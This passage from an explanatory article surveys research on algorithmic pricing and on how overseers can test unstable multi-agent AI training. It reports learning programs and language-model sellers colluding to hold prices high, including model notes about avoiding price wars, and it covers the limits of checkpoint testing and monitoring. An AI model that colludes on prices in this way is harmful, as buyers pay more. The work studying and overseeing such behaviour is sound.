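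A small example shows how speed can raise prices. Suppose each of two shops sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r its rival's, and neither has costs. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $4 and earn $32. Now suppose one shop can always respond before customers arrive. The slower shop knows that a price cut would provoke another cut, so it charges $4.29. The faster shop responds with $4.07. Both earn more than before, and the faster shop earns more than the slower one, even though neither threatens or punishes the other.

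Brown and MacKay fitted a richer model to their data and estimated that these differences in technology raise average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%. The estimate depends on the model's accuracy because it compares the actual market with a simulated one in which all the retailers set prices simultaneously. The price gaps themselves could partly reflect other differences between the retailers.

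*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that a seller that sets prices faster than its rival and commits to a pricing rule can push prices up, even if the rival is short-sighted. Buyers can end up worse off than under full collusion. In simulations where the rival used a learning rule, prices quickly converged to these higher levels.

Fixed pricing rules can also push prices up without limit. Brown and MacKay recount that one Amazon seller priced a book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $24 million in 52 rounds, and the real book's price rose nearly that high.

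### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence that pricing software weakens competition comes from German petrol stations, which must publish their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

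Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, put the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all adopted the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) quotes the figure of 28% for two-station markets, which also appears in a 2020 draft of the study. Once every station in a market had adopted, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. This fits the idea that the software deters price cuts by punishing them.

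However, the researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such changes occurred within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test. To separate the effect of the software from a station's other reasons for adopting it, they used the adoption rate of the station's brand. They never saw the algorithms and don't know whether rival stations used the same one. The margins also don't show whether the programs were still learning, or whether prices had settled or were cycling around a higher average.

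### Learners that settle on high prices

Simulations allow researchers to observe the learning itself. Many use Q-learning, in which a seller keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price in each situation. After every round, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

Here s is the situation, often the prices everyone charged in the last round, and p is the price the seller has just tried. The learning rate α sets how fast estimates change, and δ sets how much the seller values future profit. The seller usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others.

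In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues ran two Q-learners against each other in a simulated market. They typically settled on prices that gave them most of the extra profit a monopoly would earn. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. In 2021 Timo Klein had Q-learners set prices in turn. Some runs settled on a constant high price and others ended in Edgeworth cycles, with profits above the competitive level in both cases.

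Unlike the FTRL players in most of the theorems, these learners can respond to what a rival did in the last round, so they can learn to answer a price cut with one of their own. In the theory of repeated games, such responses can make almost any price between cost and the monopoly price stable, but the theory doesn't predict which price learners will reach.

Whether prices settle is therefore a poor guide to whether the outcome is good. Two undercutting programs on Amazon settle at cost, the best result for buyers, while two Q-learners may settle near the monopoly price. In Musolff's model, prices never settle, and buyers still pay about the monopoly price on average. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that learning programs can also coordinate on prices below the competitive level when sellers choose both prices and advertising and searching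 takes buyers a lot of time or effort.

### Collusion or incomplete learning?

High prices in these simulations may arise because the agents learned to punish undercutting, or because they never discovered that undercutting is profitable. In 2023, Calvano and others called the first kind of collusion genuine and the second spurious. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attributed seemingly collusive results to poor exploration.

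*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that the second kind can happen. Suppose every entry in both sellers' tables starts at zero, and both happen to charge a high price throughout the experimentation period. Their estimates for that price rise above zero, while their estimates for undercutting stay at zero because neither has tried it. When experimentation ends, both sellers keep the high price forever. The same argument works for the competitive price, as long as it earns some profit, so where the market ends up depends on chance.

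The theorem's lower bound on the probability of this outcome can be tiny. With 15 possible prices, two sellers have a 1 in 225 chance of both picking a given price in the first round, and the bound covers only runs in which they do so in every round of experimentation. The true probability may be much higher. Chica and colleagues also show that the learned tables can instead contain real punishments, including one in which a single price cut ends cooperation for good. This strategy is an equilibrium if the sellers value future profit enough, but the version without punishment generally isn't, because either seller could gain by undercutting.

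Programs that learn about demand separately from their rivals can also end up with high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that fit a simple model of demand and then choose the best price under that model, and finds that they can settle on high prices without threats or punishment. One known cause is that sellers' price experiments move together. In the example with two shops, if both always change their prices together, each sees its sales fall by one unit for every dollar increase, although raising its own price alone would reduce its sales by two. Each then concludes that demand is 12 − p and charges $6, the price they would choose as a cartel, instead of $4.

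The right response to high prices depends on why they are high. Better algorithms should lower prices if the sellers had failed to explore, but might make sellers that punish price cuts better at doing so. Researchers can test for the difference by freezing one seller's strategy and training a new learner against it. If the new learner earns more by undercutting, the high price was not an equilibrium.

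### How long ordinary learners take

Learning sellers often end up with low prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, prices had fallen to near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings. The main exception was UCB, which picks the price with the most optimistic profit estimate. Two UCB sellers stayed near the highest price allowed.

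If both sellers in this market have no swap regret, a stricter measure than ordinary regret, their average profits must fall almost to zero. Having no ordinary regret doesn't guarantee this.

Markets settled slowly when sellers learned only from their own profits. Half of those markets took more than 600,000 rounds to settle at prices near cost, and some took several million. At one price change an hour, 600,000 rounds is 68 years. When both sellers could work out what every other price would have earned, they settled within 10,000 rounds, which is still more than a year. The prices sellers charge early in learning may therefore matter more to real customers than the prices they eventually settle on.

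### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without training in the market. It reads a prompt with past prices and profits, writes notes for itself, and chooses a price. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that such sellers charge more than the competitive price. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the models' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. When the researchers inserted such text into a model's notes and reran the experiment from that point, prices rose. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may not determine its price.

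Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on what information the model gets. In one setup, it got every past price, including its rival's, and chose a new price each round. Two such sellers kept prices high even though the cheaper one got all the customers, and buyers kept only 15% of the total surplus. In the other, the model got a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and chose a probability distribution over prices. Prices then fell to near cost, and buyers kept 95% of the surplus.

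To find the cause, they changed one feature at a time in a market with less intense competition. Choosing a distribution made little difference. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. They ran each version only five times, and the runs varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Markets with both kinds of seller could cycle. In one run, a seller with the full history held a high price while its rival, which couldn't see that price, learned to charge a little less. The first seller occasionally cut its price to win customers back, then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues call this "anchor-and-harvest". When the rival could see the price, both settled near the maximum, and the rival still earned two thirds of the profit.

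Adding sellers had no simple effect. Three identical sellers with the full history kept cycling, while four eventually held the maximum price and split the market equally. But each result comes from a single run of 300 rounds, so another run might have ended differently. The cycles may also be temporary, and Bichler and colleagues don't claim that either the cycles or plateaus are equilibria.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two identical, patient language models sustain high prices, and that differences between sellers generally make those prices harder to sustain. A difference in model size can instead help sustain them, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. A plain instruction to avoid collusion also changed prices, whereas it would have no effect on a Q-learner.

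In Microsoft's simulation *Magentic Marketplace*, language models acted for both customers and businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. The best models got customers close to the best possible outcome, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results got much worse in larger markets. All the models tended to accept the first offer, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. This would give businesses a strong incentive to compete on speed. These results show how well the market matches buyers and sellers, but not whether prices would settle over time.

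### Fixed models and learning rules

The language models in these experiments have fixed weights, so a model's prices change only because it reads a longer history and its own earlier notes. The convergence theorems don't cover this case because they assume a specific rule that turns past payoffs into the next strategy. A language model has no such rule, and a different summary of the same events may change its behavior.

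For one set-up, Bichler and colleagues found a simple rule that imitates the model well. The rule keeps most of its previous price distribution, shifts some weight towards recently profitable prices, and rarely tries higher ones. But some sequences of rival prices make its regret grow in proportion to time, so it isn't a no-regret rule and lacks even the guarantee that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The rule also doesn't explain the sellers that hold high prices.

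Fixed models also competed against sellers that were still learning. The version that saw only summaries earned 71–72% of the profit against four standard learners over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. That advantage might not last, since 2,000 rounds are far too few for most of these learners to settle. The version with the full history earned only 29% against one fast learner that could use its rival's price.

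None of these experiments updates the weights of rival language models based on their profits in a shared market. Such an experiment would be closer to the setting of the theorems, but neural networks would still violate some of the theorems' assumptions.

### Has anyone measured a real market?

Nobody appears to have measured the potential and harmonic parts of a real market. Bichler and colleagues published potentialness figures in 2025, but only for stylized auctions and contests. Measuring a real market would require knowing each seller's profit at every combination of prices, including combinations that have never occurred. Five sellers with 21 possible prices each have about four million combinations. Researchers could fill in the gaps with an estimated demand model, like the one Brown and MacKay fitted, but that model's errors would affect the result.

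Even an exact measurement might not predict prices. The example with two shops is an exact potential game, with potential

φ = 12(p₁ + p₂) − 2(p₁² + p₂²) + p₁p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shops' prices. Simple learners that take small steps settle at the maximum of φ, where both charge $4. But the shops charge $4.29 and $4.07 if one reacts faster, and $6 if both misread demand. The split describes a single round in which the shops choose simultaneously and know their payoffs. Sellers that respond to one another's past prices are playing a larger game, with a different set of strategies to split.

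## What can still be predicted and overseen when training does not settle?

When training does not settle, an overseer can often predict averages and ranges of behaviour, but not what the systems will do at a particular moment, so testing the final system once is not enough. Developers can test many checkpoints (versions saved during training) and many pairings of agents, but these tests are better at finding instability than at ruling it out.

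### What one checkpoint reveals

A single test is most informative near a strict equilibrium. Learning in small steps brings the players back after a small disturbance, so the system will keep behaving much as it did during the test. The overseer only has to confirm that each player would lose by switching alone. With ten players and five actions each, that means checking 40 switches instead of the whole payoff table. The result holds only while the payoffs, the players and the learning rule stay the same. For neural networks, nobody can list every alternative strategy, so developers have to train an opponent to search for a profitable one.

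When training is recurrent, a checkpoint captures only one point on an orbit, so whether a run passes a test can depend on when it stops. In the earlier Matching Pennies loop, each player swings between 90% and 10% heads. No opponent can exploit the row player as it passes through 50%, but a quarter of a loop later, an opponent could win an average of 0.8 points a round.

Under continuous-time exponential weights, the product of all four action probabilities stays constant, so an overseer who knows the game and sees both players at a single checkpoint can work out the whole loop, including its extremes. Finite steps and noise push the players outwards from this loop, so the forecast gets worse with time.

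### Why no score can keep rising

Developers usually track training with a number that should keep improving, such as a rating or a benchmark score. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Disc Game Dynamics* that no continuous measure of the current strategies can keep improving if play is recurrent.

When play is recurrent, no continuous measure of progress can rise without later falling. Suppose a measure h never falls and has risen by 0.1 since the start. It must then stay at least 0.1 above its starting value forever. But recurrent play comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point, and because h is continuous, its value must also come back close to where it started. The same argument rules out a measure that goes up and down while its future minimum keeps rising. A measure can stay constant along each path, like the product in Matching Pennies, but then it doesn't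 measure progress.

The score assigned to each strategy should be continuous, so that almost identical strategies get similar scores. Scoring each strategy by how long training took to reach it would guarantee that the score rises during training, but two almost identical strategies could have completely different scores, so we would learn little about how the system behaves.

A benchmark is usually continuous in this sense. Suppose developers score the row player in Matching Pennies against a fixed opponent who shows heads 70% of the time. On the loop above, the score moves between −0.32 and +0.32, so developers who watched only the rising half of the loop would report steady progress.

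Lechon-Alonso and colleagues study exponential weights in symmetric two-player zero-sum games, but the argument needs only recurrence, so it also covers harmonic games. It doesn't cover measures that depend on the past. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all strategies so far gets closer to equilibrium. The argument doesn't apply either if the agents also gain a general skill, because play is then not recurrent. Play may take longer than any real training run to return close to an earlier state, so a score that rises throughout a run doesn't prove lasting progress.

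Some features of the orbit remain predictable. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that near an equilibrium that uses every strategy, learning behaves like a set of independent pendulums whose frequencies can be calculated from the payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1, a population that plays against itself completes a small loop in 10.9 units of time. A tester could use the length of a loop to decide how long to keep sampling.

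### Averages under chaos

Chaos limits forecasts much more severely. Suppose small differences double every round, and an overseer knows the share of drivers on a road to within 0.1 percentage points. After nine rounds, the error has grown to about 50 points. Measuring ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about three rounds.

Even when training does not settle, its long-run averages can sometimes be computed. Bielawski and colleagues do this for the two-road congestion game using invariant measures. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over states that stays the same when every state moves forward one round. It is "natural" if the distribution of states visited over time approaches it from typical starting points in some region. When the drivers' share on the first road alternates between 7% and 93%, the natural measure gives each value a probability of one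 half. Under chaos, it can spread over whole intervals. Once the natural measure is known, it gives the long-run average of any continuous quantity, such as cost or regret, without simulating play round by round.

Some averages look normal even when training does not settle. The average share of drivers on the first road still equals its equilibrium share b, so anything that depends linearly on the share, such as the cost of using that road, also averages its equilibrium value. Total cost curves upwards, so its average is at least as high as at equilibrium and reveals the swings. Regret also reveals them, because regret per round is proportional to the average of (x − b)², where x is the current share. In the 7–93% example, each road's average cost looks normal, yet a driver who always used the same road would have a 42% lower cost than the others. An overseer should therefore track the spread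 and the extremes as well as the average.

The averages may also depend on where play starts. For one setting of the learning rate and the roads, Bielawski and colleagues find that some starting points lead to a cycle of four rounds and others to a cycle of six. Very small changes in the settings can alter the type of long-run behaviour. Their evidence for some of the chaotic cases is numerical, and they leave open the problem of games whose state takes more than one number to describe. The method is therefore established for a small family of games and is only a proposal for larger systems.

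### Reading a training log

For neural networks, developers can look for similar patterns in the record of a training run. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) treats the agents' parameters or action probabilities as the state of a dynamical system. It estimates the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which nearby paths separate, and the correlation dimension, which describes the shape of the set of states that training visits.

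| | Settled | Cycle | Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lyapunov exponent** | negative | about 0 | positive |
| **Correlation dimension** | about 0 | about 1 | above 1 and not a whole number |

Recurrence plots mark every pair of times at which the agents were in nearly the same state. Regularly spaced diagonal lines mean the agents keep repeating a path. The plots are two-dimensional no matter how many parameters the agents have.

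Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained pairs of agents with deep Q-learning, which estimates values with a neural network instead of a lookup table. Over eight runs of the prisoner's dilemma, the exponent was about 0 and the dimension was 0.44. In Matching Pennies, the exponent was 0.039 and the dimension was 1.15. Matching Pennies looks chaotic by the criteria in the table, but the researchers interpret it as cycling. Noise, like chaos, separates nearby paths, so a small positive exponent in a noisy run is weak evidence of chaos. The difference between the two games is more convincing than the classification of either.

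Training may converge to a bad result. When exploration faded to zero in Matching Pennies, the agents converged to a fixed point. Without exploration, agents normally pick the same action every time, and Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in which both players do that, so one of them would gain by switching. The diagnostics therefore can't replace a test against a trained opponent. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also propose rewarding agents for low exponents and dimensions, so that training favours stability, but they have not tested this.

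Playing saved checkpoints against one another is an established test, but its results depend on when the checkpoints were saved. If a weakness appears during a tenth of each loop, ten checkpoints saved at random times have a 35% chance of all missing it, and thirty have a 4% chance. Evenly spaced checkpoints can do much worse, because if the spacing matches the length of the loop, they all capture the same point in it.

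### Pairings that behave unlike self-play

Two agents can be unstable together even if each is stable alone. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes two AI agents that control a mobile network. One adds spare capacity to keep delays low, and the other removes it. Both act on old measurements, so each keeps adjusting in the same direction without seeing the effect of its last few steps. If the measurements lag by five steps, an agent overshoots its target by at least five steps' worth of adjustment.

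In an experiment with two separate surges in demand, the shared capacity limit moved again during the second surge in three of five repetitions when the two agents ran together, but never when either ran alone. Testing the agents separately would have missed the problem, and a single joint test would have missed it in two cases out of five.

Language models' behavior similarly depends on their partner. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When asked only for an action, the three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated in every round, both with copies of themselves and with one another. Llama-3-8B almost always defected, and each larger model soon defected too when playing against it, in all six mixed pairings, with ten runs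 of each.

The researchers call the effect contagious, but only one of their models defected by default, and the effect weakened when the models reasoned step by step. The experiment shows that self-play can fail to predict how a mixed pairing will behave, but the models' weights stayed fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if the models trained together.

Tests that only count actions can mistake predictable play for equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, pairs of larger models showed heads about half the time, as in equilibrium, but mostly by alternating. If one player shows heads, tails, heads, tails while the other shows tails, heads, tails, heads, both show heads exactly half the time, but the column player wins every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found cases of this kind. Testers therefore need to record the payoffs and the order of moves as well as how often each action occurs.

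Copies of one model can have trouble coordinating when they need to act differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves in games played once, without communication. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the game's worst symmetric equilibrium. Many models did well when both players had to choose the same action, since identical reasoning tends to give identical answers, but several open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions.

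Success in pairs did not carry over to teams either. Most of the 11 open-weight models scored below 0 in most of the team games with three actions. Full testing therefore has to cover teams as well as pairs, and 20 models form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three.

### Estimating the payoffs

Match results also provide a payoff table, where the rows and columns are agents or checkpoints and each cell holds an average result. Such a table always contains errors. For a fixed pair of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is the total that the two players could gain by deviating. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that if no payoff in the table is wrong by more than ε, the exploitability calculated from it is wrong by at most 2ε.

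The equilibrium itself, however, can change sharply when payoffs change slightly. In the earlier example with three agents and a rock-paper-scissors effect of size c, the equilibrium jumps from agent 3 to almost entirely agent 2 as c rises from 0.99 to 1.01. No payoff changes by more than 0.02, so the exploitability of any fixed pair of strategies changes by at most 0.04. An overseer with noisy data should therefore estimate how exploitable the current agents are before trying to identify the equilibrium.

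Even that takes many matches. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, estimating all 190 pairings of 20 agents to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 5,300 matches per pairing, or about a million in total. The exploitability estimate can still be off by up to 0.1.

Logs from normal use are less informative than planned matches. Near a strict equilibrium, agents almost never try the alternatives, so the log lacks the payoffs needed to tell whether the equilibrium is strict. Overseers have to test those alternatives deliberately. They should also calculate equilibria with ordinary software rather than a language model. Nie and colleagues gave a language model with nine billion parameters unfamiliar zero-sum games, all of which linear programming can solve. With four attempts at each game, the model found a good approximation to the equilibrium in only 34% of games with two actions per player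 and 2% of those with five.

### What safety reports propose

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats unstable dynamics as a safety risk in its own right. Its main historical example is the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. According to the report, there were no known cases of chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems as of early 2025.

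It suggests that regulators could require several safeguards in safety-critical areas. None is an established way to stabilise learning AI systems, but the simple games in the table give some idea of what each would do.

| Safeguard | Players with losses xy and −xy | Drivers on two roads |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller updates** | spiral outwards more slowly | settle if the updates are small enough |
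| **Updates at different times** | circle on a fixed ellipse | settle if they switch one at a time |
| **Fewer agents** | no effect, since there are only two | can safely use a higher learning rate |
| **Return to earlier strategies** | repeat the same path | repeat the same path |

A pause in trading or training gives people time to react, as the trading halt did in 2010. But if nothing else changes, the agents resume where they left off.

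Changing the learning rule has stronger support. Optimistic learning provably converges in harmonic games if all players use it. Changing the payoffs can also work, but too small a change may achieve nothing. In Matching Pennies, a designer could give the column player a bonus whenever the coins match. The players still cycle if the bonus is below 2 points, but settle on matching if it is above 2, so the designer must know the payoffs fairly well. Settling may also be undesirable, since sellers that learn how to set prices sometimes settle on high ones.

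By 2026, broader safety guidance included multi-agent stability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for adversarial tests of several agents working together and for monitoring groups of agents after deployment. Its companion report on AI agents lists multi-agent stability as one of ten principles for managing the agents' risks, but states that practices for multi-agent systems are still a subject of research.

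Who can act on such advice depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can test every pairing and impose a learning rule. If several organisations share a platform, they need common rules, and their incentives may conflict. The open internet has no central authority, and a company may not even know which other agents its own will meet. Reid and colleagues say researchers and standards bodies still have gaps to fill, including methods for evaluating multi-agent systems.

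### Do real agents fit a finite game?

Real AI agents may fit these models badly. A language model can write any text, so its possible actions are practically endless. Its developers rarely know what the other parties want, and its opponents change whenever a company releases a new model.

Payoffs may not even be enough to predict what such an agent does. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept the structure of the prisoner's dilemma but renamed the actions Circle and Square and presented the game as a neutral task. Cooperation among the larger models fell from 100% to 36–52%. When the researchers kept the words Cooperate and Defect but changed other parts of the prompt, those models still cooperated in at least 89% of rounds.

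A partial solution is to put whole agents in the table instead of their individual moves. The table then records how the agents actually behave, including how they react to words, and nobody has to list their possible outputs. But the results apply only to the prompts and tasks tested.

A further reduction is possible when agents are interchangeable, because only the number choosing each action matters. Sinishaw and colleagues use this to cut the payoff table for two teams of three agents, with three actions each, from 729 cells to 100. With 100 interchangeable agents and three actions, there are 5,151 cases instead of about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

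Lechon-Alonso and colleagues offer another reduction for symmetric two-player zero-sum games. They rewrite the game as a sum of disc games, so a few coordinates can replace a long description of each agent. Agents with the same results against everyone get the same coordinates, which removes duplicates. For some games, a finite number of disc games reproduces the payoffs exactly. For others, it approximates them, and adding more disc games reduces the error.

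The diagnostics of Rudd-Jones and colleagues work directly on the path of training, including its noise, and don't need a payoff table. But the largest test involved only three agents, and the researchers expect the computation to become difficult in very large systems. The estimates also describe only the run that produced them, and another run may behave differently.

Changing opponents are harder to deal with. Developers can keep a table of 20 agents current, because adding another agent takes only 20 new pairings, but the new agent can create a cycle that no earlier test could have found.
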